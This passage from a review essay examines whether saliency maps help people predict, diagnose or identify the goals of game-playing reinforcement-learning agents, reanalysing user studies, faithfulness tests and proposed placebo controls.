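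Even if all the figures are right, solving a puzzle is different from predicting an agent's move. A puzzle has one correct move, which a player can find by studying the position without knowing anything about Stockfish. The map is drawn for Stockfish's move, so when Stockfish finds the solution, the map is a hint about which pieces are involved. A chess teacher could give the same help by circling those pieces. A higher score therefore doesn't mean that the players understood how Stockfish chooses its moves.

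To test that, researchers would need positions where the agent doesn't choose a strong move, for example because a weaker program makes a typical mistake. A player who understood the program would predict the mistake, while a player who only used the map to find strong moves would not. As in the Pac-Man task, the players would have to make these predictions without seeing a map of the move they were predicting.

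The chess study suggests that the method used to draw a map can make a big difference to the people who use it. Puri and colleagues observed that Greydanus's maps often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. They also compared the methods without a puzzle-solving task. They asked three experts to mark the important pieces in each of 100 puzzles, then drew ROC curves using the pieces marked by a majority as the signal. SARFA agreed best with the experts, which makes its maps good hints for people. Towers and colleagues included SARFA in their 2025 test of goal identification, which is closer to a test of understanding.

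### Heatmaps of value and pictures of what was missing

Some explanations look like saliency maps but show something else. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, asked 81 people to predict which way an agent would go in a simple grid world with a goal, dangerous blue squares and harmless shapes. After each prediction, all participants saw the correct answer, and three of the four groups also received an explanation.

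The paper's own method explains the agent's route in sentences. During training, extra networks learn how strongly each source of reward, such as the goal or the blue squares, influences each state. A program then compares the agent's route with an alternative and reports the main difference, for example that going down passes dangerous obstacles while going up feels safer. A second group of participants saw the average Q-values of the two routes, such as 9.85 and 9.69, and a third saw a heatmap.

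The heatmap coloured each position by the highest reward the agent expected to collect from there, so it was not a saliency map. A square next to the goal would be bright because the goal is near, even if changing that square had no effect on the agent's move. The study therefore had no saliency-map condition, and its results aren't evidence for or against such maps.

People who read the sentences had about five times the odds of getting both scored predictions right, compared with people who received no explanation (p < 0.05). They also did better than the heatmap and Q-value groups, but not significantly. With about 20 people per group, a comparison between two explanations would be likely to detect a difference only if it were around 40 percentage points or more.

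The comments from the heatmap group may still be relevant to saliency maps. Only 32% found the heatmap useful, compared with 81% for the sentences, and several people wanted to know why the agent valued some areas more than others. The sentences named the objects responsible. A saliency map does point to objects, but viewers still have to work out why the marked places matter, as they did with the heatmap.

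In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) studied a newer type of agent, which learns a model of how its world changes and uses that model to train its policy. They showed 70 people videos of a simulated robot failing to make coffee. Participants had to work out what someone had changed in the kitchen by choosing one of four objects and one of four possible changes to it, so guessing would be right one time in 16. Everyone saw four snapshots from each video, and just over half also saw a generated picture next to each snapshot, showing how the world would have had to look for the robot to act correctly.

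Singh and colleagues report that the pictures significantly improved people's understanding of the agent. The task was diagnosis rather than prediction, and the pictures were not saliency maps, but the experiment points to a limit of saliency maps. In two of the four scenarios, the researchers had removed an object from the kitchen. A saliency map can mark only what is in the agent's input, so it could not have highlighted the missing object, while a picture of the expected scene could show it in its usual place.

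## Can people use maps to spot a flawed agent or name its goal?

A saliency map could reveal a fault in how an agent uses what it sees, though not an object missing from the kitchen. In experiments from 2018, 2021 and 2025, people used maps of game-playing agents to try to identify an agent's flaw or goal. The maps seemed to help when the answer was a place on the screen, but to help very little when it was the agent's goal.

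### An agent that read its moves off the screen

In 2018 Greydanus and colleagues built an agent with a known fault. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each game frame, which showed the most likely move of a strong expert agent. They then trained a new agent to predict the expert's moves from these frames, which it could do by reading the hint and ignoring the game. A control agent was trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so it had to rely on the game. Both kinds of agent scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The researchers' blur maps showed a clear difference between them in all three games tested.

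They then asked 31 students at Oregon State University to judge two agents playing *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The students watched videos of both agents without maps and answered multiple-choice questions. They then watched the same videos with maps and answered again. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of students:

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Without maps | With maps |
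|---|---|---|
| control agent (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| hint-reading agent | 15 | 8 |
| can't tell | 5 | 5 |

Of the 26 students who chose an agent, 42% were right without maps and 69% were right with them. The paper does not report how many students changed their answers in each direction, which determines whether this rise is statistically significant. The p-value is 0.016 if seven switched to the right answer and none switched away from it, but 0.065 if nine switched to it and two switched away.

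The answers to another question are more convincing. Students were asked what the hint-reading agent mainly used to make its decisions. Without maps, 21 said the ball; with maps, 21 said the hint pixels. But only 18 chose the control agent as more robust, so at least three students identified the hint pixels and still misjudged which agent was more robust.

No group watched the plain videos twice. Asking the same question again after adding something to the videos also suggests that the answer should change, which may have made some students switch. But a second viewing alone is unlikely to have led so many of them to the hint pixels.

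This fault was about as easy as possible for a map to reveal, because it was in one spot at the top of the screen and the students had a sound agent for comparison. Other flaws take more interpretation. In the table-tennis game *Pong*, Greydanus and colleagues had an agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the agent set up this shot, its map highlighted little except its own paddle, not even the ball. They inferred that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that worked only because this opponent always behaves the same way. The students were not asked to diagnose a flaw like this, which would require a viewer to know how the opponent behaves.

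### Important moments and random ones

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested saliency maps on three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. The first agent's reward was the ordinary score. The second was rewarded only for eating energy pills. The third received the ordinary score, minus an extra 100 each time a ghost caught it.

Each agent played for 10,000 steps, far more than anyone would want to watch, so the researchers cut its play down to a video of five moments with a little of the action before and after each. They chose the moments in two ways. In the random videos, every step had the same chance of selection, so common situations dominated. For the other videos, a program called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV scored the importance of each step:

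I(s) = highest Q(s,a) − second-highest Q(s,a)

In the invented example from the first section, going right is worth 120 points and going left 40, so the importance is 80. If going left were worth 118, the importance would be 2, because the two moves would be almost equally good. The program picks the most important steps but skips any that look too similar to one it has already picked.

The study had 133 participants from Mechanical Turk in four groups of 33 or 34. Two groups saw the random videos and two saw the important moments. In each pair, one group saw the plain video and the other saw it with a green saliency map laid over it. The maps came from a version of LRP that marks fewer areas than the usual one. LRP is one of the heatmap methods in Labarta and colleagues' survey. The researchers blacked out the score so that it would not reveal the answers.

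Participants first watched a video of each agent, described its strategy, and chose from a list of six objects up to three that mattered most to the agent. They gained a point for choosing Pac-Man, whose position all three agents relied on, and for each object connected with the agent's goal. They lost half a point or a whole point for each wrong choice. In a second task, they watched videos of two agents and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. The correct choice was the agent with the higher average score, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

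| Moments shown | Maps | Object score | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | no | 1.50 | 54% |
| random | yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| important | no | 2.50 | 70% |
| important | yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Huber and colleagues conclude that the choice of moments mattered more than the maps, and the object scores strongly support this. On average, showing important moments raised the score by 1.4 points, while adding maps lowered it by 0.4. The published confidence intervals imply a margin of about 0.6 points on each figure, so showing important moments clearly helped, but it is unclear whether the maps had any effect.

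The second task gives much weaker support. Showing important moments raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points and showing maps raised it by 6, each with a margin of about 10 points. Adding maps to important moments made almost no difference, but the data are compatible with anything from a 13-point loss to a 15-point gain.

The maps may even have harmed people who saw random moments, whose object scores fell by half with maps. The researchers tested only whether maps improved scores, and they report p = 0.965 for this comparison. A test for harm would have given about 0.035, but they had not predicted harm, so this is only a hint.

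The best result for the maps came from the written descriptions. Among people who saw important moments, those with maps scored 2.13 and those without scored 1.50 (p = 0.088). The difference came mainly from people correctly writing that the agent paid attention to the area around Pac-Man, which the green marks showed directly. But this was true of all three agents, so it could not help anyone tell their goals apart.

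This also suggests why the choice of moments mattered so much. At an important moment, the agent has a clear reason to prefer one move, and viewers can see what it does. The agent trained on energy pills will probably head for one. At a random moment, it may be running along a corridor, eating dots that earn it nothing, and a map of that moment will mostly show the corridor. Huber and colleagues found that seeing important moments helped people identify the agents' goals, while maps helped them identify what the agents attended to. An agent can pursue energy pills even when its map is strongest around Pac-Man, because it needs that part of the screen to steer.

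Most participants seem to have ignored the maps. When explaining their answers in the first task, they mentioned the green marks in fewer than one in three explanations on average, and they did so even less often in the second. One participant wrote, "I do not believe that the green highlighting was useful or relevant".

### Pictures of a screen that would change the move

Some of the same researchers then moved away from saliency maps. The 2022 paper *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* cited the maps' disappointing result as a reason to combine video summaries with reward bars instead.

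Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, tried counterfactual pictures, which show how the screen would have to change for the agent to make a different move. Suppose Pac-Man does not take the shortest route to an energy pill. If the picture for that route shows the same screen without a ghost, the viewer can infer that the agent was avoiding the ghost and had not missed the route. The pictures come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce realistic images while another learns to tell them from real ones.

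The experiment again used three Ms. Pac-Man agents, one trained on the ordinary score, in which blue ghosts are worth the most, one on energy pills, and one on surviving. For each agent, participants saw still pictures of five important moments and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They scored one point per agent if they chose the right object and no wrong ones, so the maximum was 3. Choosing Pac-Man did not affect their score.

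The 30 people who saw no counterfactual pictures scored 0.80 on average. The 28 who saw pictures from an older method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw pictures from the new one averaged 1.65. The new method's group scored significantly higher than both the group without counterfactual pictures (p = 0.001) and the older method's group (p = 0.038).

The researchers recruited 30 people for each group but excluded some, including anyone who never looked at the explanations, so the group sizes differ. The control group had no explanations, so this rule could remove careless participants only from the other two groups. Even if the seven people missing from the new method's group had scored no better than the control group, its average would still have been 1.45.

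No group in this experiment saw saliency maps. The paper instead compares its result with the 2021 study, reporting 50% of the maximum score for counterfactual pictures and 37% for maps, although the counterfactual score of 1.65 out of 3 is 55%. The two studies used different agents and scoring methods, so comparing each explanation with its own control group is more informative. The counterfactual pictures raised the score from 27% to 55% of the maximum. In the 2021 study, participants scored 2.55 points with maps and 2.50 without them, or 37% and 36% of the maximum if the paper's figure for maps is correct.

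The altered screens helped people understand the agents' strategies, even though only 46% to 59% of them produced the intended move when the researchers fed them back to the three agents. This better understanding did not help people choose the right agent for a job. The three groups did about equally well when asked which agent should play to score more points or to survive longer. Huber, Demmler and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score many points from blue ghosts, but people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

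### Four goals and four explanations

The 2025 study by Towers and colleagues put a saliency map in direct competition with other explanations. The 100 participants, whom the researchers recruited online and paid £5 each, had to name the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent. The four agents introduced in the first section differed in their rewards:

- "Eat dots" earned 1 point for each dot.
- "Eat energy pills and ghosts" earned 1 point for each energy pill and each blue ghost.
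- "Survive" earned half a point for every step it stayed alive.
- "Lose a life" lost half a point for every step it stayed alive.

For each type of explanation, the researchers explained every agent's play on the same 20 game screens, which made 80 questions. Each question received five answers, for a total of 400 per type. Participants answered four questions on each type, in random order.

This design avoids the main problem with the 2018 matching task, in which the layout of the screen could give away the answer. The same screen appeared with explanations from all four agents, so someone who looked only at the screen would be right 25% of the time on average, whichever goal they named. The table shows the results, where k means the same as in the matching and prediction tasks.

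| Explanation | What participants saw | Accuracy | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| similar situation | a video of the agent from its training | 53.0% | 37% |
| reward forecast | a description and chart of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 13% |
| next action | a sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% | 5% |
| saliency map | a picture made with SARFA | 22.5% | below 0 |

The detailed results give 91 correct answers out of 400 for the saliency maps, or 22.75%, slightly more than the average in the table. The standard error is

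√(0.2275 × 0.7725 / 400) ≈ 0.021

so the 95% confidence interval runs from 18.6% to 26.9%. It includes 25%, which means that the maps did not demonstrably mislead people, even though the score was below the chance level. The upper end is more informative. An accuracy of 26.9% would give a k of about 2.5%, or one recognised goal in every 40 questions. The Pac-Man prediction task of 2018 was too small to rule out a useful benefit from maps, but this experiment comes close to ruling one out for its own task.

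The calculation treats the 400 answers as independent, but people who see the same map may make the same mistake, which could widen the interval by a point or two at each end. The scores show little sign that some participants read the maps better than others. If everyone had the same 22.75% chance on every question, about 64 of the 100 would get at least one answer right, and about four would get three or all four right. The actual numbers were 67 and five.

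### Which wrong answers people gave

A confusion matrix counts how often people gave each answer for each true goal. For the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong in all four cases:

| True goal | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| eat dots | eat energy pills and ghosts |
| eat energy pills and ghosts | survive |
| survive | eat energy pills and ghosts |
| lose a life | eat dots |

Towers and colleagues think people consistently misread the maps because they and the network disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a goal. This is possible, but guessing would often produce the same pattern. If all four answers were equally likely, the right one would fail to come first about three-quarters of the time for any one goal, and about 32% of the time, or (3/4)⁴, for all four. The clearest mistake was on the agent trained to lose a life, where 37 of the 100 answers were "eat dots",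 but there is still about a 6% chance that guessing would produce at least one of the 12 possible mistakes 37 or more times.

The confusion matrices also show that some of the apparent successes of the other explanations were partly due to bias toward certain answers. With sentences describing the next action, people identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time. But they chose "survive" in 144 of all 400 answers, including about 32.5% of those on the other three agents. So the sentences contained some information about survival, but less than a comparison of 46.5% with the 25% chance level would suggest.

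People shown the reward forecasts did better than guessing mainly because they identified the agent trained to lose a life 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from a minus sign. Accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%. Even with the videos, people mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that hunts energy pills and ghosts slightly more often (46 answers) than they identified it correctly (41).

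### Confident and wrong

With the saliency maps, people were "confident" or "very confident" in 188 of their 400 answers, and 45 of those (23.9%) were correct. Of the answers they marked "unconfident" or "very unconfident", 17.5% were correct. Towers and colleagues call this rate significantly lower than the rest, but the difference has a p-value of about 0.16.

The area under an ROC curve (AUC) drawn from the confidence ratings, with correct answers as the signal, measures how well people knew when they were right. The AUC is about 0.53 for the saliency maps, so a correct answer was only slightly more likely than a wrong one to have the higher rating. For the videos it is only about 0.56, so although people were right much more often with videos, they were not much better at knowing when they were right.

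Misplaced confidence could do harm in practice, because someone checking an agent with such a map would feel sure of its goal about half the time and be wrong in three out of four of those cases. The researchers would not have noticed the problem from participants' overall ratings either. Participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand the agent's goal, and gave the maps 3.23 out of 5 and the reward forecasts 3.01, although they were right more often with the forecasts.

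### Was the map ever meant to show a goal?

A defender of saliency maps could object that a map of what influenced one move was never meant to reveal a long-term goal. Towers and colleagues describe SARFA as a method for explaining the next action. Puri and colleagues designed it to leave out objects that affect all moves equally, so it may not mark an energy pill that raises the value of every route, even though the pill could be the best clue to the agent's goal. The results fit this objection, since people did best with the two explanations that look ahead.

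The objection explains the low score, but people who want to use maps to check an agent still have a problem. Greydanus and colleagues wrote that certain flaws in their agents would be difficult or impossible to understand without saliency maps, and one of those flaws led them to the reward function. But a person can't learn from a SARFA map of a single screen whether an agent is pursuing the right goal. People did slightly better with a sentence that only described the next move, though the difference was borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05).

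Showing people more maps might not be enough to help them identify an agent's goal. In a 2021 study, participants watched maps over five moments of each agent's play and were still no better at choosing the objects connected with its goal.

SARFA maps also do not show whether an object attracts or repels the agent. A strongly marked ghost is consistent with the agent trained to survive, the agent trained to lose a life and, if the ghost is blue, the agent trained to hunt it. The object saliency maps of 2018 would distinguish the first two, because a nearby ghost should lower the value of a move for the agent trained to survive and raise it for the one trained to lose a life. The 2025 study did not include such maps, so it does not show whether they would reveal an agent's goal.

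Whether maps help may also depend on who uses them. Gyevnar and Towers note that an explanation that helps a researcher debug an agent may not help ordinary users decide how far to trust it. In the 2021 study, participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research did better with maps. When they compared agents using important moments, they chose correctly 2.5 times out of 3 on average with maps and 1.6 without. But one group had only four such people and the other only five.

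Towers and colleagues list several weaknesses in their study. Some participants said the survey or the explanations confused them. Each person answered only four questions per type of explanation, and the researchers did not check attention after the opening questions. The agents also sometimes pursued their goals poorly, which could make even an accurate explanation misleading.

Most of these problems affected all four explanations, and the same people were right 53% of the time with the videos, so inattention or poor play cannot fully explain the result with maps. Confusion is a more serious possibility, because an unfamiliar kind of picture needs more introduction than a video. Participants answered a comprehension question about each explanation, but they did not practise working out a goal from a map. Each person answered only a few questions, which makes individual scores unreliable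 but has much less effect on the average over 400 answers.

The 2025 study also differed from the hint-pixel experiment in showing participants one agent's map at a time, while the students in 2018 could compare two agents. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers, too, usually make maps for a single agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye. The 2025 study produced maps from all four agents for each of its 20 screens, so a future test could show participants the four maps of a screen side by side and ask them to assign one to each goal. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and a higher score could come only from differences between the maps. If people still scored 25%, either the maps would contain no visible trace of the goals or people would be unable to recognise it.

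## When people fail, is the fault in the map or in the reader?

In October 2025, people who saw saliency maps identified a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal no more often than they would have by guessing. A result like this has three possible explanations. The map may be unfaithful, marking a ghost when the dots drove the agent's decision. It may be faithful but easy to misread, as Towers and colleagues suspect. Or people may read a faithful map correctly and still fail because it doesn't contain the information they need to answer the question.

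Test scores alone cannot separate these explanations, but other observations can:

| Explanation | What researchers would observe |
|---|---|
| unfaithful map | Changing the marked objects hardly affects the agent's choice, or scrambling the network's weights hardly affects the map. |
| missing information | Maps from agents with different goals are so alike that even a computer program trained to sort them by goal cannot do it. |
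| misreading | The maps are faithful and the program can sort them, but people still answer wrongly. |

The program would have to sort maps it had not seen during training, because otherwise it could memorise the answers. More than one explanation can also be true.

### Turning claims into predictions

Researchers can also misread saliency maps of their own agents. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that they used saliency maps to make 46 claims about agents. All 46 were based on the assumption that the agent was focusing on the marked areas, and 40 also included an explanation of what the agent had learned or why it behaved as it did. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

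Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every such claim in the same form: objects X are strongly marked, so the agent has learned to recognise Y, which leads it to behave in way Z. Researchers can then change the game and check whether the maps change as the claim predicts. For this, they used ToyBox, a rebuilt set of Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly, so the altered screens are still proper game screens. The usual ways of making a map alter the pixels, which can produce screens the game would never show.

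The researchers tested three claims they had formed by watching agents play with saliency maps. The first was about *Breakout*, where a gap through the wall of bricks, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top rows. The map strongly marked a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the map should mark a tunnel similarly in another place. But the marks became weaker when the researchers shifted the bricks left and stronger when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

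The map may still have been faithful despite this result. A network may respond to a gap in one part of the wall but not to the same gap elsewhere, and a faithful map would then change when the gap moved. The mistake was to treat a mark on one tunnel as evidence of a general skill. The test also measured the marks rather than the agent's shots, so it doesn't show whether the agent aimed at the moved tunnel.

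The second claim concerned *Amidar*, a maze game similar to *Ms. Pac-Man*. The maps often marked the score display as strongly as the player's figure, so the agent might have been using the score to follow a familiar route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways: they froze it, reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change reduced the agent's reward by a different amount, but the marks on the score stayed much the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in the marks was only 0.04 to 0.27.

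Here the map correctly showed that the score mattered, since tampering with the score harmed the agent's play. But the map was missing information about how the agent used the score and which changes would do the most damage.

The third claim was that *Amidar* enemies have stronger marks when they are close to the player, which would suggest that the agent had learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues measured the marks and distances in 1,000 frames and concluded that there was no correlation. That is slightly too strong, because one of the five enemies tended to have stronger marks when it was close (r = −0.275), while another showed the opposite pattern (r = 0.119). A third correlation, printed as −0.298, should probably be −0.030, which fits its p-value of 0.35.

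The researchers then moved the enemies closer or farther away, which had almost no effect on the marks. All five correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04. Judging by the p-values, most of the enemies had about 110 to 150 observations, which gives each correlation a margin of error of roughly 0.17. Distance could still have a weak effect, but not one strong enough to explain the −0.275. This claim was mostly a misreading, because the pattern the researchers saw in the videos largely disappeared when they measured it.

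Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. People can use a map to guess what an agent might be doing, but they need an experiment or other evidence to confirm it. Greydanus and colleagues used maps this way when an odd pattern led them to check their agent's rewards. The evidence for Atrey and colleagues' conclusion covers only three claims about agents trained with one algorithm on two games, and they picked behaviours that were unusual, interesting or well known. Still, their conclusion helps explain the poor results of tests with people. Participants usually can't run experiments on the agent, so they have to treat the map as an explanation.

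### Scrambling the network

Researchers can check one part of faithfulness without viewers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. They drew a new map after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its maps should look very different from the originals.

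When the network's weights were randomized, maps made from the plain gradient or with Grad-CAM changed, but those made with Guided Backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same, even when all the weights were random. Those maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a photo.

Yet people in the 2016 test did better than chance with Guided Grad-CAM pictures, so a map that fails this check can still give people correct information. That information probably comes from the Grad-CAM part of the picture, while the Guided Backpropagation part adds fine detail, mostly from the photo.

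Looking at a map is a poor way to judge whether it is faithful to the network. When Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's layers, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after many layers, although its pattern of positive and negative values had lost its connection with the original almost at once. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, and warn that an analyst could mistake some of the resulting maps for those of a properly trained network.

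Whether a method passes also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures and did as well as the plain gradient. Even a random network may produce a map that outlines the object in a single-object photo, so the earlier failures may be partly due to the photos.

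*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) used the scrambling test to compare five methods that alter the screen and measure the effect. The agents were deep Q-networks playing four games, including *Ms. Pac-Man*. Most of the maps changed substantially when the weights were scrambled. The clearest exception was the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when only the output layer was scrambled. This is a serious weakness, because that layer has the most direct influence on the agent's choice.

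The cause was the formula, which adds up the score changes for all the actions. When the researchers measured the change for only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the output layer. Object saliency maps were not in the benchmark, but they also use only the chosen action's value, so they should not have this particular problem.

### Uncovering the most important pixels first

A map can pass the scrambling test and still mark the wrong objects, because the test only shows that the map depends on the weights. Huber and colleagues therefore also used an insertion test:

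1. Hide the whole screen behind black or random noise.
2. Uncover the 84 pixels that the map ranks highest, about 1.2% of the screen.
3. Feed the result to the agent and record its output for the action it chose on the full screen.
4. Repeat with the next 84 pixels until the whole screen is visible.

If the map is faithful, the output should rise early, because the first pixels uncovered are the ones that matter most. The insertion score is the area under this curve. The researchers used two outputs: Q, and the advantage, which is how much the value of the chosen action exceeds the overall value of the situation. They also scored random maps as a baseline. The table gives average scores over 1,000 *Ms. Pac-Man* screens. The occlusion method covers one patch of the screen at a time with a black square.

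| Map | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise | Q, black | Q, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 1.70 | −0.74 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| occlusion | 1.23 | −0.52 | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| blur | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| random map | 0.06 | −0.22 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

SARFA was the best at finding what gave the chosen action its advantage over the others, but only when the screen was covered with black. With noise, it did worse than a random map. A version of SARFA that used blur instead of black scored 1.12 for the advantage with noise, but did little better than a random map with black. These methods therefore show what would happen if an object disappeared in one way, and the result may differ if it disappeared in another way.

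The benchmark can't establish whether the SARFA maps in the 2025 goal test were faithful, because the two studies used different agents and the result depends on how the method hides objects. Its results still make unfaithful maps a possible explanation for the low score. Researchers who test maps on people should publish insertion scores for the same maps, preferably using more than one way of hiding the screen.

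However, more faithful maps may not help people. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for image classifiers and related systems, and found that the choice of method had surprisingly little effect on how well people did. Müller also notes that automated measures of faithfulness typically disagree with user study results.

### Totals for each object

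In late 2025, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* provided better evidence that maps can reveal what an agent relies on. It adds up the marks on each type of object over 50 screens and reports a percentage for each type, such as the ball or the paddle, so viewers don't have to judge a heatmap by eye. The maps came mainly from LRP.

In *Breakout*, saliency maps for agents trained with two algorithms had about 60% of their marks on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with two others. This suggested that changing the bricks' appearance would hurt the first group more. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the first group lost nearly all its reward at some points in training, while the second group played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall made no measurable difference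 to either group. The maps had therefore correctly shown which agents were vulnerable to which change.

Another experiment used two versions of *Pong* with two balls. The second ball earned no reward in one version, while in the other the agent also earned a reward for hitting it with its paddle. The totals differed so consistently between the two versions, with 50 agents trained on each, that they clearly contained information about the reward (R = 0.97, where 1 means complete separation). When the agents could reach only one of the balls, they usually went for the one with the stronger marks on the maps, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours.

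So an agent's saliency maps can contain information about its goal. This makes it less likely that missing information explains the results of the 2025 goal test, but doesn't rule it out. The *Pong* totals combined many screens, and the two rewards concerned different objects, whereas participants in the goal test saw a map of only one screen at a time. Researchers could calculate the same kind of totals for the four Ms. Pac-Man agents and check whether a program can tell the agents apart, first from one screen and then from 20.

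These studies support simpler claims than the ones Atrey and colleagues tested. Finding that an agent relies heavily on bricks lets us predict what happens when the bricks change, but it doesn't imply that the agent aims at tunnels.

### Faithful maps and wrong answers

People may misread a map because they compare it with the map they expect. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) sets out a way to test this. Participants guessed which of two labels an AI would give to a photo, with or without a saliency map. In a separate experiment with the same 89 photos, people outlined the areas they thought important for each label. The average of these drawings served as an estimate of the map people would expect.

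In *Ms. Pac-Man*, people may expect the saliency map of an agent that hunts energy pills to highlight the pills, but a faithful map may be strongest around Pac-Man. Researchers could ask one group to draw the map they would expect for each goal, then show real maps to another group and ask which goal the agent has. If the second group mostly chooses the goal whose drawings look most like the real map, even when that goal is wrong, their mistakes come from their expectations rather than random guessing.

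Even when we know what an AI relies on, a wrong answer from someone reading its saliency map could be the fault of either the reader or the map. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), researchers had approximate evidence that their networks relied more on the picture in a photo than on a caption printed on it. Fifty people used saliency maps to judge which of the two mattered more, and they were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The readers may have been at fault, but the researchers also thought the maps did not make the answer clear. Measuring how much of each map's colour lay on the caption would have helped to separate the two explanations.

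Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, came closer to showing a problem with how people use maps. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photos of dogs with the AI's labels and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the AI for sale. One AI had learned to rely on the background. With each of the three kinds of map, most participants who saw this AI said the map did not highlight the part of the photo they expected. Yet some still recommended it, and the median rating was 2 with two kinds of map and 3 with the other. Many people apparently noticed the warning sign but were not sure what to do about it.

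Testing people with a map known to be correct can also help show whether the map or the reader is at fault. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) included an "oracle" explanation in a user study alongside maps made with SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. If people do well with an oracle but badly with ordinary maps, the ordinary maps are probably to blame. If they also do badly with the oracle, a more faithful method is unlikely to help until people learn to use maps better or researchers change the task.

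### Placebo maps

In medicine, a new drug has to work better than a placebo, because people may feel better just from being treated. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) notes that placebo controls are not the norm in tests of human-machine interfaces. A placebo map would look like a real saliency map but contain no information about the agent's decision.

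None of the experiments on game-playing agents described so far included a placebo map. In the tank-game study by Anderson and colleagues, for example, the maps' weak benefit may have arisen partly because an extra picture made people look at the game more closely. A placebo map would also have made them do this.

There are two main ways to make one:

- **A randomised network.** Researchers scramble the agent's weights and draw the map for the same screen and the same action. This tests whether people benefit from anything the network learned.
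- **A different agent.** Researchers use the map that another trained agent produces for the same screen. It should look more plausible, and it tests whether people learn something specific to the agent in question.

Real and placebo maps both keep the layout of the screen, so participants could not use the layout to tell them apart, as they might have in the 2018 matching task. But researchers must first check that the placebo maps differ from the real ones. With Guided Backpropagation, a randomised network produces almost the same map as a trained one, so the group shown real maps and the group shown placebos would do equally well, whatever their skill at reading maps.

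The experiment also needs a group with no map. Suppose people predict 62% of an agent's moves correctly with real maps, 59% with placebo maps and 56% with no map. The real maps add six percentage points, but only three come from the information in them. If the placebo group scored 52% instead, the placebo maps would have misled people, and comparing the real maps only with the placebo maps would make a six-point benefit look like ten.

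The 2020 study of dog classifiers is the closest to a placebo test with people. One of its AIs had random weights in the top layer, so its maps came from a partly randomised network. Participants firmly rejected this AI because its labels were wrong, and rarely because of its maps. The random weights had spoiled both the labels and the maps, so the study could not measure the effect of the maps alone. To do that, the researchers would have had to show the working AI's labels with the randomised network's maps.

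Researchers can also use a control map made without the AI. In a review, Müller accepts comparisons with bottom-up image saliency, which marks the parts of a photo that stand out to the eye. This control is useful for photos, but on a game screen it might mark the ghosts because they are colourful, accidentally giving people a good clue.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) ran a more recent placebo test on written explanations, with language models as the judges instead of people. The judges were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 45.8% with a placebo and 47.9% with a real one, but these differences were not significant. Their average confidence rose from 3.81 without an explanation to 3.90 with a placebo and 3.95 with a real one, so the placebo accounted for most of the small rise. The result is not direct evidence about how people read saliency maps, but without the placebo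 group, it would have been easy to credit the whole rise in confidence to the explanations' content.

The four agents' maps in the 2025 goal test cover the same screens, so researchers could use them in a placebo experiment. Participants could watch a video of one agent and see a map from either that agent or one of the others. Participants' performance with the videos alone left plenty of room for improvement. If people did no better with the right agent's map than with the wrong one, the map would have added nothing they could use.

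## Do results from these tests carry over to practical use?

Most of the tests so far asked people which map belongs to the agent's play, what the agent will do next, or which goal it has. Outside the laboratory, people usually want an explanation to help them do something else, such as decide whether to rely on an AI system's advice. A test about the AI's behaviour that stands in for such a task is called a proxy task. A good score on a proxy task has practical value only if it predicts how well people do the real task.

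### The same explanations in two tasks

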